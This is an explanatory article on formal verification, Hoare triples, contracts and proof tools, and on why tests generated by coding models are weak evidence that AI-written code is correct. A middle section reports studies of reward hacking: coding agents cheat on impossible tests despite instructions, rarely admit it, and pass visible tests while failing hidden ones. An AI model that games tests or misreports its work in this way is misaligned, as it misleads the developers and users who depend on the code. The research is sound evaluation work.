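# Formal verification and postconditions as a check on AI-written code before release

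## Preconditions, postconditions and machine-checked proof

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets a precise description of what it should do. Testing checks only the inputs that someone tries, whereas a proof covers every permitted input. Galois' *formal methods*, an introduction by a company that verifies cryptographic code, compares this to proving Pythagoras' theorem, which could not have been established by measuring a few thousand triangles.

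The computer scientist Tony Hoare set out a logic for such proofs in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969). He expected the practice to stay rare until much stronger proof techniques arrived, and he did not think it would be easy even then. The software consultancy Thoughtworks says proofs still require specialist skill and extra time, though it adds that coding agents (language models that write and run code with little supervision) have begun to reduce these demands. These agents also give companies a new reason to want proofs, because a growing share of the code awaiting release has no human author who can vouch for it.

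Proving a program correct requires a *specification*, a precise statement of what the program must do, separate from how it does it. A function's specification usually has two parts. The *precondition* is what must be true of the inputs before the function runs. The *postcondition* is what must be true of the result when the function finishes, if the precondition held.

A plain-English request to a model is rarely a specification. Imperial College London's *The Specification Spectrum* explains that the model has to guess wherever the prompt leaves something open, and that some guesses are excellent while others miss the point entirely. The essay adds that human programmers have long worked in much the same way, relying on a short README file and many unwritten assumptions when they build on other people's libraries.

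### An example: dividing an amount of money

Take a small function, `split(total, n)`, which divides an amount of money among n people and returns a list of their shares. All amounts are whole numbers of cents. Its specification is short:

- Precondition: n is at least 1, and total is not negative.
- Postcondition: there are n shares, they sum to total, and no two of them differ by more than one cent.

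If the shares are s₁, …, sₙ, the last two requirements are s₁ + … + sₙ = total and |sᵢ − sⱼ| ≤ 1 for every pair i, j.

A hurried programmer, or a model, might write this in the language Python, where `//` divides and rounds down:

```python
def split(total, n):
    return [total // n] * n
```

The function gives everyone total divided by n, rounded down. It correctly splits 900 cents among 3 people as 300 each, but it splits 1000 cents as 333 each, which adds up to only 999. There are still three equal shares, so only the requirement about the sum fails. The function loses the remainder of the division, which can be as much as n − 1 cents, so it is correct only when n divides total exactly.

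The repair is to hand out the remainder. Let q be the quotient and r the remainder, so that total = q × n + r, with r at least 0 and less than n. Then r people get q + 1 cents and the other n − r people get q:

```python
def split(total, n):
    q, r = divmod(total, n)
    return [q + 1] * r + [q] * (n - r)
```

Splitting 1000 cents three ways gives a quotient q of 333 and a remainder r of 1, so the shares are 334, 333 and 333. The shares add up to the total for any permitted input, because r(q + 1) + (n − r)q = nq + r = total. This algebra is a small proof, and a machine can carry out the same argument.

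A *test* runs the code on chosen inputs and checks the result. Its *oracle* is the part that determines whether the result is right. If a test calls `split(900, 3)` and its oracle is the list 300, 300, 300, the faulty version passes. A test that calls `split(1000, 3)` with the oracle 334, 333, 333 catches the fault, but it would also reject a correct function that gave the extra cent to the second person. The postcondition is a better oracle here because it accepts the shares in any order and works for any input without anyone computing the answer beforehand.

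Hoare described how programmers of his day tried a program on particular cases, changed it when a result looked wrong, and came to believe it would always work after a reasonably wide variety of successes. A programmer who happened to try the faulty version of `split` on 900, 600 and 1200 cents among 3 people would have believed the same about it.

### The Hoare triple

The standard way of joining a precondition, a program and a postcondition is the *Hoare triple*:

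{P} C {Q}

C is a piece of program, and P and Q are conditions on the values of its variables. The triple is true if, whenever C starts in a state where P holds and then finishes, Q holds in the state in which it finishes. With s for the state before and s′ for the state after:

for all s and s′: if P(s), and C started in s ends in s′, then Q(s′).

Hoare himself put the braces around the program, as Gordon (2016), in *Background reading on Hoare Logic*, points out, and later writers moved them to the conditions. One of Gordon's examples is {X = 1} X := X + 1 {X = 2}, where := means "becomes". That triple is true, and it would be false with X = 3 on the right. For the money example the triple is

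{n ≥ 1 and total ≥ 0} shares := split(total, n) {n shares, sum = total, no two more than 1 apart}

The postcondition holds for the repaired function, but a single run with 1000 and 3 shows that the faulty function violates it.

When P is false, the triple guarantees nothing. A call to `split(1000, 0)` breaks the precondition, so the function may crash, return an empty list or return nonsense, and the triple remains true. Pulte notes in *Hoare Logic and Model Checking*, a University of Cambridge lecture course, that if no state satisfies P, the triple gives no information about C because every program meets it.

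The basic form also does not guarantee that the program finishes. Pulte's example is a loop that starts with X = 1 and keeps adding 1 for as long as X is greater than 0. The triple with postcondition X = 0 is true of that loop because the loop never stops, so it never reaches a final state in which X ≠ 0. This weaker guarantee is called *partial correctness*. *Total correctness* is partial correctness plus a proof that the program terminates, and Gordon observes that it is usually easier to prove partial correctness and termination separately. Termination is often the easier of the two to prove, but not always. Gordon gives a loop of a few lines that halves a number if it is even and otherwise triples it and adds 1, and no one has proved that it stops for every starting value.

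The difference matters for production code, since a payment function that hangs is useless. Hoare also counted it as a failure to terminate when a program stops because a number has grown too large for the machine or storage has run out. He thought it was probably better to rely on the running system to warn of such failures than to prove that they can't happen.

### Invariants

A loop may run a thousand times or not at all, and a proof cannot follow each pass separately. Hoare's answer was to find a condition that stays true throughout, an *invariant*. A *loop invariant* holds before and after every pass of a loop. His rule, with I for the invariant and B for the condition that keeps the loop going, is:

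if {I and B} C {I}, then {I} while B do C {I and not B}.

If one pass of the body C preserves I, then any number of passes preserves it, and when the loop stops, B must also be false.

Hoare applied this to a program that divides x by y by repeated subtraction, the arithmetic that `split` depends on. The program starts with r = x and q = 0. While y is no larger than r, it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. The invariant is x = r + y × q. When the program divides 10 by 3, the pair (r, q) goes through (10, 0), (7, 1), (4, 2) and (1, 3), and r + 3q equals 10 at every stage. The loop stops because r has fallen below 3. Together, the invariant and the stopping condition define the quotient and remainder.

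Hoare's only precondition for this program was that all its numbers are non-negative integers. If y is 0, the loop subtracts nothing and runs forever, but his triple is still true. Pulte's version of the specification requires y to be greater than 0. Gordon allows negative numbers and notes that the triple is still true. With x = −7 and y = 3, the loop never starts and r stays at −7, which is less than 3. Few people would accept −7 as a remainder, and Pulte's postcondition rules it out by requiring r to be at least 0.

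### Design by contract

These conditions entered ordinary programming largely through Bertrand Meyer's *Applying "Design by Contract"* (1992), which credits Hoare, Robert Floyd and Edsger Dijkstra with the underlying ideas. In Meyer's language Eiffel, a programmer writes the precondition after the word `require` and the postcondition after `ensure`, as part of the function itself. Meyer's model was a commercial contract. A Paris courier undertakes to deliver a parcel within four hours, provided that the customer pays 100 francs and the parcel weighs no more than 5 kilograms. The courier owes nothing if the parcel is heavier. In software, the caller corresponds to the customer and the function to the courier, so the contract determines which code is at fault. The fault is in the calling code if it calls `split(1000, 0)`, and in `split` if `split(1000, 3)` returns three shares of 333. Meyer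 also concluded that a function should not check its own precondition again in its body, because redundant checks add code and so create more places for faults. He extended contracts to whole classes of data with *class invariants*, which must hold once an object exists and after every public operation on it.

Eiffel could check preconditions and postconditions while a program ran and raise an error when one was false, but it did not prove that they would always hold. Programmers chose how much checking to switch on, and the default covered only preconditions. Like testing, this kind of checking finds violations only on the inputs that actually occur.

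### Verifiers, solvers and proof assistants

A *verifier* is a program that tries to prove, before code runs, that the code meets its specification for every allowed input. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. Its keywords `requires` and `ensures` state preconditions and postconditions, much as Eiffel's keywords do. Dafny's introductory guide gives a method that takes `x` and `y` and returns two numbers, `more` (`x + y`) and `less` (`x − y`), with the postcondition `less < x < more`. Dafny rejects the method because `y` might be zero or negative, but accepts it once the programmer adds the precondition `0 < y`. Dafny also proves that the code cannot divide by zero or read past the end of an array, and that it terminates, except in loops that the programmer has specially marked.

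Most of the logical work happens in a *solver*, the automatic logic engine that a verifier calls to check the formulas it derives from the code. Dafny translates the program into an intermediate language called Boogie, which generates those formulas and passes them to a solver named Z3. The process is automatic but needs hints. *Accessible Software Verification with Dafny* (Leino, 2017) explains that the programmer typically supplies the loop invariants, while the verifier fills in the steps between them and flags whatever it cannot prove. A flag may mean that the code violates its specification, or that the tool failed to find a proof of something true, and the guide warns that telling the two apart can be difficult.

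A *proof assistant* leaves more of the proof to its author, who usually writes it with the help of automation. In a system such as Lean, a small core program called the kernel checks every step, in the same way whether the author is a person or a language model. Lean's manual describes the kernel as doing nothing except checking, so a bug in the surrounding automation cannot make a false theorem pass.

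### Two questions to keep apart

Pulte begins his course by noting that programmers write programs that do not meet their specification and specifications that do not meet their expectations. *Verification* means checking a program against its specification, and *validation* means checking the specification against what people wanted.

Any competent verifier would reject the faulty `split`. But if whoever wrote the specification had forgotten the clause about one cent, a verifier would accept a function that gives all 1000 cents to the first person and nothing to the other two, because the three shares still sum to the total. Every step of the proof would be valid. The verifier cannot detect the omission because it checks the code only against the written conditions. Dafny's guide notes that the proof shows code matches its annotations, "assuming they are correct, of course!"

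Such omissions are easy to make. Pulte asks for a specification of a program that puts the larger of X and Y into Z, and offers the obvious answer that Z must end up equal to Y if X ≤ Y, and to X if Y ≤ X. A program that sets all three variables to 0 satisfies this specification, because the specification doesn't refer to the starting values of X and Y. Galois illustrates contracts with a monitor that should shut down a reactor when the temperature leaves a safe range. The contract requires the function to return true for every reading below 2,200 and false for every other, and a tool can prove that it does so for all integers. But the contract treats a reading of minus 5,000 as safe, even though such a reading would point to a broken sensor.

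According to Imperial College London's essay, a complete specification for a large application is often longer and harder to write than the program, so the need for precision moves to the specification without shrinking. Even the full postcondition for `split` doesn't specify who receives the odd cent. The repaired version always gives it to the first person in the list. If a company had promised it to the customer with the oldest account, the function could break that promise and lead to a complaint, despite being proven.

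## Why tests written by the model do not clear its code for release

A coding agent that finishes a function will often write tests for it, run them and report that they all pass. The value of these results as evidence depends mostly on where the tests' expected results came from, though a reviewer could take them for the evidence a careful programmer would supply.

### The oracle problem

Knowing what code should output is harder than running it, even on thousands of inputs, because the correct answer has to come from somewhere other than the code, such as a written requirement or a person who understands the business. Software researchers call this the *oracle problem*.

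Suppose a model has written the faulty version of `split`, which rounds every share down, and someone then asks the same model for tests. The model reads the code, works out that `split(1000, 3)` returns three shares of 333, and writes:

```python
def test_split_with_remainder():
    assert sum(split(1000, 3)) == 999
```

The test looks thorough because it covers a total that doesn't divide evenly, but it passes only because its oracle is the faulty output. If a colleague later repairs `split` so that the shares add up to 1000, the test will fail, and the colleague will have to work out whether the new code or the old test is wrong. A test that passes on faulty code and fails once someone fixes the fault is a *fault-enforcing test*.

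Older tools had this weakness by design. EvoSuite, which generates tests for Java, treats the current program as correct and builds its oracles from what the program does. The resulting *regression tests* can warn that behaviour has changed, but they can't expose a mistake already in the logic. Language models seemed likely to do better, because they can read names and comments and guess what a function is for. *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis, 2024) tried four models on code from 24 Java projects and found that their oracles mostly captured what the program did, whether or not its developers intended it. Performance rose by up to 15.40% when the tests used names chosen by developers instead of those generated by EvoSuite, so the models did use clues about intention when they had them. The paper still concluded that a person should inspect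 every oracle a model suggests.

The survey *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (2025) covers 20 oracle generators built on language models. Of these, 75% put the program under test into the prompt, and 30% include a specification.

### Tests written before and after the code

In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured the harm of showing a model its own code when it writes tests. They had five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, write ten solutions to each of a large set of programming exercises. They kept solutions that ran but gave wrong answers, discarded those that failed more than half of the exercise's reference tests, and chose the hardest remaining fault for each exercise. The models then wrote tests under different conditions. A test counted as detecting a fault only if it failed on the faulty solution and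 passed on a correct one.

Tests that a model wrote in a fresh session, from the task description alone, caught 25% of the faults. Tests it wrote in the same conversation as the faulty code caught about 14%. Giving the model the description alongside the code raised detection by only 1.9 percentage points over giving it the code alone. When the model can see the code, it seems to rely on that and make little use of the description.

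The researchers tried asking the models to summarise the code first, to reason step by step, or to question and correct their own tests. Each method did worse than simply withholding the code and giving the models only the description. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests with the self-questioning prompt and 4,374 from the description alone, but the smaller set caught more faults. Many teams watch line coverage, the share of lines of code that the tests run. It was above 90% in all but one combination of model and prompt, and it had no consistent relation to how many faults the tests caught.

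The models had made these mistakes themselves, so the result is more relevant to AI-written code than a trial with artificial bugs would be. The models did better when they could not see the code, but they still missed three-quarters of the faults. The set did, however, exclude the easy ones.

### What happens to such tests in a real project

A bad test does more harm in a real project than in a short exercise, because the project may keep it for years. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis studied this in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (October 2026). They used 145 merged *pull requests* (proposed code changes) from three large open-source Python projects: SciPy for scientific computing, IBM's quantum-computing framework Qiskit, and the data-analysis library pandas.

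The researchers injected faults into the functions that each pull request touched by making small mechanical edits, such as swapping one comparison for another or changing a constant. This gave them 60,780 faulty versions. They discarded every version that failed the project's own tests, assuming that nobody would have merged it. For each remaining version, a model then had up to eight attempts to write a test that distinguished it from the original. The researchers dropped the versions for which the model failed to write such a test, because an edit with no observable effect isn't a fault.

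Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote a regression test for each faulty version. It saw the code from before the pull request, the faulty code from after it, and the difference between the two, but never the correct version. It had up to six turns to produce a test that ran the changed lines and passed. The researchers ran each finished test on the faulty code and on the correct code, which allows four outcomes:

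| Kind of test | On faulty code | On correct code | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-revealing | fails | passes | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Fault-enforcing | passes | fails | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Weak | passes | passes | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Invalid | fails | fails | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

In all three projects, tests that enforced the fault outnumbered tests that revealed it, by between 3.5 and 6.5 to one. The exact shares are uncertain because a minority of pull requests account for much of the total, and SciPy's true share could be anywhere from 8.4% to 26.2%. In 92 of the 145 pull requests, at least one test enforced an injected fault.

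In one SciPy example, the injected fault reversed a check for a missing optimizer, so calling the function with its default settings raised an error. The model wrote a test that required this error. Between 37% and 57% of the tests that enforced a fault expected an error in this way. Even without those, tests that enforced a fault outnumbered tests that revealed one by at least 2.6 to one.

Every version in the experiment contained a fault that the existing tests had missed, and most real changes presumably don't. These percentages therefore don't measure how often generated tests enforce faults in ordinary work.

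The researchers next followed 2,480 fault-enforcing tests through as many as 49 later pull requests, putting the same fault back into each later version of the code. Between 83% and 91% of the tests still passed with their fault present at the end. Nearly all the others left the study because someone had rewritten the faulty lines. Only seven faults, all in pandas, ever made a generated test fail, and only because later code happened to crash on them. A test written by the project's own developers eventually failed on the fault in 36% of cases in SciPy, 6% in Qiskit and 8% in pandas.

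Faults can also accumulate. In 246 simulated histories, Charoosaei and colleagues started from one pull request and added a random fault, and a test enforcing it, at later ones. The code gained about one fault for every two pull requests, and the longest histories ended with more than 20 at once. At the end, 83% to 92% of the faults still had a working test that enforced them. Faults interfered with one another's tests only 55 times in 44,974 test runs. The projects' own tests caught at least 14% to 30% of the accumulated faults. The true figures could be as high as 34% to 57%, because some tests failed only when all the faults were present and the researchers could not tell which fault was responsible. They call this a deliberately adverse stress test and do not offer it as a model of how real faults accumulate.

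All of these faults were artificial, made by mechanical edits that resemble slips in arithmetic and logic. They probably under-represent faults in algorithm design. The study also used only one model, one of Anthropic's smaller ones, on three mature projects. The researchers suggest that stronger models might make the problem worse by following instructions more closely, but did not test this.

A bigger complication is the rule for deciding which tests to keep. Test generators normally accept a test only if it passes on the code in front of them. This rule excludes every test that reveals a fault, because such a test fails on the faulty code. The table includes revealing tests only because the researchers also kept tests that were still failing when the model ran out of turns. Part of the imbalance therefore comes from a procedure that spends six turns pushing the model to agree with the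 code, and the size of that part cannot be determined from the study. It should also be the easiest part to fix. A team can treat a failing generated test as a sign of a possible fault in the code, as a developer would, instead of asking the model to change the test until it passes.

### Where generated tests do help

Generated tests still have some value. In the 2024 study, oracles from language models scored up to 2.96% higher than EvoSuite's on the share of artificial faults caught. That gain is small, but the models tested are now old.

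Bodicoat, Jahangirova and Terragni (2025), in *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation*, had a more encouraging result. For each of 36 real bugs from Java projects, they took a test that exposed the bug, deleted its oracle, and asked GPT-4o-mini and an older coding model, StarCoder, to write a new one. When the prompt contained only the rest of the test, the new oracle failed on the buggy code and passed on the fixed code 41% of the time. Adding the whole buggy class to the prompt raised this to 54%.

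Reading faulty code helped here, which seems to contradict the drop from 25% to 14%. This is probably because Bodicoat and colleagues gave the models no description of the task, so the models had to work out what the code was for mainly from the class itself. In the paper's worked example, a function that fails to copy some data properly has a comment beginning "Deep copy", so the prompt contained the requirement next to the code that broke it. The researchers also gave the models an input they knew would trigger the bug, and finding such an input is a large part of a tester's job.

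Another approach is to withhold the code from the model that writes the tests. For *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (July 2026), Ma and Eisty wrote plain-language requirements for ten real bugs in one Java project and had five models write test oracles from them. Four of the models produced oracles that agreed slightly more closely with the requirement than with the program's actual behaviour. DeepSeek-V3, the best of the five, agreed with a reference oracle for the requirement 88.9% of the time and with the program 85.9% of the time. Gemma-3n's oracles agreed very slightly more with the program, and none of the models handled a bug that involved counting decimal digits.

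Ma and Eisty describe their study as a pilot. It covers ten bugs and uses older models, and the researchers wrote each requirement after looking at the fix, which a team cannot do for a bug it hasn't found yet. Still, the result, like that of the larger study by Konstantinou and colleagues, suggests that a model writes better oracles when it works from the requirement and cannot see the implementation.

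### Models that pass the tests without doing the task

Even if a person writes good, independent tests, a model given those tests as a target may produce code that passes them without doing what the person wanted. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, or cheating.

*ImpossibleBench* (2025) measures cheating on tests with programming tasks whose tests contradict the task description, so that no honest solution can pass. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports 17 experiments on problems from this set, with 20,111 agents from six frontier models. Its instructions forbade the agents to change or bypass the tests and told them to stop and explain if the task was impossible. An honest agent could either stop and explain or follow the task description and let the contradictory test fail.

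In the original 2025 results, GPT-5 cheated on 54.0% of the impossible tasks based on real software repositories. Models generally cheated less on short, self-contained problems. Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, while OpenAI's models improved less from one generation to the next.

Some newer models have continued to improve. *Reward Hacking*, a second-hand summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a cheating rate of 37.5% for that model on impossible coding problems, compared with 45.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. When the prompt discouraged cheating, the rates fell to 20.0% and 37.5% respectively. The problems may differ from those in *ImpossibleBench*, so these figures cannot be compared directly with its results. They suggest that an explicit instruction reduces cheating but does not come close to eliminating it.

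Not every new model has improved. In June, METR (2026), which evaluates frontier models, reported that it had detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. METR's estimate of how long a software task the model could handle depended heavily on how it counted the cheating attempts. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, so the finding is probably fair to the company.

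Asking the model whether it cheated is not a reliable check. Britain's AI Security Institute found that, in cybersecurity exercises, models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time, possibly in some cases because they had misunderstood the rules. The figure may not apply to everyday programming. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported from the same study that GPT-5.6 Sol's written reasoning contained no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of cases.

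Impossible tasks are artificial, and most teams want to know how far a passing test suite overstates the quality of ordinary work. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 larger jobs, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see tests that exercised each feature separately. A second, hidden set combined the same features, as a real user would, and added no new requirements. For a database, the visible tests might check joining, grouping and filtering one at a time, while a hidden test would use all three in one query.

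Nearly every agent passed nearly all of the visible tests, but Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden ones. The largest gaps between visible and hidden scores grew by about 27 points with each tenfold increase in program size. On jobs of more than 25,000 lines, the worst gap was 100 points, meaning that the code passed every visible test and no hidden one. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Stronger models had smaller gaps, though none reached zero, and giving the agents more rounds of work did not reliably help.

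Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, which seems too strong. The agent deliberately exploited the tests in some cases, but an agent can also make ordinary design mistakes, as people do, and build features that work separately but fail when combined. The cause matters little for a release decision, because in both cases the program passes all the visible tests but doesn't work.

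### Sending test-passing code to a prover

A group based mainly at Stanford University took programs that had passed their tests and tried to settle by proof whether they were correct. Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues, in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, begin with a calculation. If a program gives a wrong result on a fraction ε of inputs, the probability that it passes k randomly chosen tests is

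(1 − ε)ᵏ

A thousand random tests will miss a fault that affects one input in 10,000 about 90% of the time. The fault in `split` is far easier to find. With three people, two out of every three totals leave a remainder, so the chance that five random totals all miss the fault is (1/3)⁵, or 1 in 243. This assumes that the oracle checks for the right sum. If the oracle is copied from the code, more inputs don't help, because the test accepts the wrong answer every time.

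Amrollahi and colleagues used two collections of small programming tasks in Lean, 342 tasks in all. Each task had a specification and a set of tests. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 each wrote a program for every task. When a program passed its tests, the same model had 50 attempts to prove that the program met the specification. If those failed, it had 50 more to prove that the program violated the specification on some permitted input.

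Across both models and both collections, 382 programs passed their tests. The models proved 66 of them correct and none wrong, leaving the other 316 undecided.

The researchers acknowledge that most of the undecided programs, which make up five out of six of those that passed the tests, are probably correct, and every one they inspected was. No program was refuted, which on tasks this small counts slightly in favour of the tests. This is weak evidence, because a refutation required a model to guess a failing input and then prove that the program failed on it. The tests also rejected 40% of Claude's programs and 34% of GPT-5.1's on the harder collection before any proof began. The experiment measures how often these models could support their code with a proof, and in spring 2026 they mostly couldn't.

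The same paper has stronger evidence against relying on tests, in six bugs from widely used Python libraries where the faulty code passed the project's tests. One bug was in a function in SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, that lists the *derangements* of a sequence, the rearrangements that leave no item in its original place. The code compared each candidate with a sorted copy of the sequence instead of the sequence itself. This makes no difference if the input is sorted, but for the input 1, 0 the function accepted 1, 0, in which nothing has moved. A short Lean condition requiring every position to differ from the original rejects the faulty code and accepts the repair.

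The six specifications had a median length of 28 lines, so they did not take much effort to write. But the researchers wrote them from bug reports, after the faults were public, and selected these six from about twenty attempts. An ordinary test on the input 1, 0 would also have caught the SymPy bug, if anyone had thought of it. But whoever writes the condition needs to know only what a derangement is and doesn't have to guess which input will fail.

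### Tests as ceremony

The programmer Mark Seemann, in *On epistemological soundness of using LLMs to generate automated tests* (2026), objects to the practice on more general grounds. He argues that people have reason to trust a test when they have seen it fail as it should. In test-driven development, a programmer writes a test before the code, watches it fail, and then writes the code that makes it pass. This small experiment gives some reason to believe that the test checks what it is meant to check. A model that writes tests for finished code skips the experiment. If nobody then engages with the tests, Seemann says, they are "mere ceremony", and they may do harm by making people feel safe.

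Seemann suggests several remedies. A programmer can briefly break the code on purpose to see whether the generated tests fail. A model can write a test before the code, provided a person reviews the test, sees it fail, and checks that the model didn't change it while making it pass. People can also write the tests themselves and leave the code to the model, though Seemann doubts many will, since most programmers dislike writing tests.

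Breaking the code on purpose would expose many of the weak tests in the October study, which pass whatever the changed lines do. The test that expects 999 would still go undetected. If someone sabotages the faulty `split` so that its shares add up to 998, that test fails as it should, and the programmer trusts it more than before. Seemann does say that seeing a test fail doesn't prove it correct. Writing the test first protects better against this mistake, because there is no code yet to copy the wrong answer from.

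### A specification copied from the code

A specification can go wrong in the same way as a test. Suppose the model that wrote the faulty `split` also has to supply its postcondition, and works from the code. A natural answer is that there are n shares and each equals total divided by n, rounded down. It follows that

s₁ + … + sₙ = n × ⌊total / n⌋

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For 1000 cents and 3 people the right-hand side is 999. The postcondition is precise, it is true of the code for every permitted input, and a verifier should have little trouble proving it. The verifier would then accept the faulty function and reject the repaired one. A fault-enforcing test at least makes its claim about a single input, whereas this proof would endorse the fault for all of them.

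Amrollahi and colleagues raise a version of this objection to their own proposal, noting that a model that writes both the specification and the proof is checking its own work. They want human experts to review each specification. A fresh session that sees only the requirement couldn't copy from the code, but the model could still misread the requirement the way it did when it wrote the code. The specification for `split` needs a clause saying that the shares add up to the total. Nothing in the faulty code implies that clause, so it has to come from whoever wants the money divided.

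## Choosing the kind of check: assertions, property tests, model checking or proof

After a team derives a postcondition from the requirement rather than from the code, it has to choose how to check the code against it. The effort ranges from writing a few lines of Python to 20 person-years of specialist work on a single program. The checks differ mainly in how much of a program's possible behaviour they cover.

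### What testing can establish

A function that takes two 32-bit integers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs. At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take about 585 years, so testers have to take a sample and reason from it.

A program that fails on a fraction p of inputs passes n independent random tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so a run of passes also puts an upper limit on p. Suppose 3,000 random tests all pass. If the program failed on 0.1% of inputs, the probability of this would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. More generally, when all n tests pass, the 95% upper bound is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A payment service that called such a function ten million times a day could still see 10,000 failures a day.

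*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes a case that suited this kind of reasoning. A power company wanted to show that the software protecting a nuclear reactor would fail on no more than one in 1,000 demands to shut the reactor down. To support that claim with 99% confidence, the software had to handle 4,603 demands without failing. Everyone agreed that the company's simulator produced realistic demands and that each response could be judged correctly. Few teams that release ordinary software have such a simulator or a reliable way to judge every response.

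The calculation also changes if a test fails and someone repairs the program. Littlewood and Wright found that repeating the original test is too lenient when the failure came early. If the program fails on the first demand, the repaired version should have to pass 6,634 more. They also point out that a program put through the same test repeatedly will eventually pass by luck, even if nobody fixes anything. When a coding agent edits a function and reruns random tests until they pass, the function can also pass by luck, so the final clean run is weaker evidence than it appears.

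The bound applies only to inputs drawn from the same distribution as the tests, and an attacker's inputs come from a different one. If one password in 2⁶⁴ opens every account, random testing will almost certainly miss it, but someone who reads the code may find it in an afternoon.

Testing alone cannot show that software is reliable enough for the most demanding uses. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a system that may fail with a probability of at most one in a billion during a ten-hour mission. Testing one copy until it failed would take more than a million years on average. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years to appear.

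### A fault that ordinary tests miss

Binary search finds an item in a sorted list by looking at the middle, discarding the half that cannot contain the item, and repeating. Most programmers learn it early, and many would compute the middle position like this:

```java
int mid = (low + high) / 2;
```

A signed 32-bit integer can't exceed 2,147,483,647. If `low` is 1,500,000,000 and `high` is 1,600,000,000, their sum of 3,100,000,000 is too large and wraps round to −1,194,967,296. Half of that is −597,483,648, so the program tries to read the list at a negative position. Java stops with an error, while in C the result is unpredictable.

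Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, tells the history of this fault. Jon Bentley proved a binary search correct in his book *Programming Pearls*, and tested it, but it contained this line. Bloch had written the same line in Java's standard library, where it stayed for about nine years before it broke someone's program. Bentley's proof assumed that the line computed the average of two numbers, which is true of whole numbers in mathematics but not of 32-bit ones. The fix is to compute `low + (high - low) / 2`, which never produces a number larger than `high`. Bloch also suggested a fix for C, which he corrected in 2008 because the C standard did not guarantee it would work.

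The midpoint calculation overflows only in lists of about a billion items or more. A list of that many 32-bit integers takes up four gigabytes, and hardly anyone puts one in a test suite, so thousands of tests of the whole search could miss the fault. Two or three tests of the midpoint calculation by itself would probably catch it, because about half of all pairs overflow when `low` and `high` are drawn evenly from all the non-negative 32-bit integers.

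### The range of checks

The table lists the main options, roughly in rising order of assurance. Model checking of a design comes last because it covers a different kind of mistake.

| Check | What a pass covers | What someone must supply | Where it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postcondition checked at run time | The calls that actually happen | The postcondition, as code | Any postcondition that is cheap to evaluate |
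| Property-based test | A sample of generated inputs | The postcondition and an input generator | Most functions with a property someone can state |
| Bounded model checking | Every permitted input, up to a limit on loop passes | A short test harness and the limit | Arithmetic and memory handling with short loops |
| Deductive verification | Every permitted input | Contracts and loop invariants | Small, stable, important functions |
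| Proof assistant | Every permitted input, including properties that need deeper mathematics | A full proof | Cryptography, compilers, difficult algorithms |
| Model checking of a design | Every order of events in a small model | A model of the design | Programs whose parts run at the same time |

### Postconditions checked at run time

As in Eiffel, a program can evaluate a function's postcondition each time the function is about to return. For `split`, this takes three lines:

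```python
assert len(shares) == n
assert sum(shares) == total
assert max(shares) - min(shares) <= 1
```

With these lines in place, the faulty version that rounds every share down would stop the first time someone divided 1000 cents among three people. The check runs on every call, including an attacker's. It can't supply the right answer, so the customer gets an error message instead of a payment. Python also ignores `assert` statements when run with its optimisation option, so a check that must always run needs an ordinary `if` that raises an error.

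Checking `split` takes one or two passes over a short list. Other postconditions take much longer to check. When binary search doesn't find an item, the only direct way to confirm that it is missing is to read the whole list. For a billion items, that check takes a billion steps, compared with about 30 for the search. A team can still run a slow check like this on small lists during testing.

### Property-based tests

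A *property-based test* runs the code on many generated inputs and checks a stated property on each. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, write what such a test approximates as

for all x: if pre(x), then P(x, f(x))

where pre is the precondition, f the program and P the property. A *generator* supplies values of x that meet the precondition, and the oracle checks P. In Hypothesis, a widely used Python library, a test of `split` looks like this:

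```python
@given(st.integers(0, 10**9), st.integers(1, 1000))
def test_split(total, n):
    shares = split(total, n)
    assert len(shares) == n
    assert sum(shares) == total
    assert max(shares) - min(shares) <= 1
```

The line above the function is the generator, which draws totals of up to a billion cents and between 1 and 1,000 people. When an input fails, Hypothesis looks for a smaller one that also fails. For the faulty `split`, the smallest failing input is 1 cent split between 2 people, who both get nothing.

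Hypothesis tries 100 inputs by default. By the rule of three, 100 passes show only that the failure rate is below about 3%, and even that is a rough guide because Hypothesis does not draw inputs evenly. *An Empirical Evaluation of Property-Based Testing* (2025) planted small artificial faults in 40 Python projects and found that the average property-based test caught about 50 times as many as the average unit test. A short run finds most of what a longer one would, since 76% of the faults that the property-based tests caught turned up within the first 20 inputs. However, even a long run may miss faults like the midpoint overflow, because the generator may never produce the right kind of input.

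The property can also be too weak. Naziri and colleagues give the example of a sorting test that checks only whether the output is in order, so a function that loses some of the items passes. The Imperial College London essay that recommends property-based testing for AI-written code has the same gap in its sorting test. A function that always returned an empty list would pass it.

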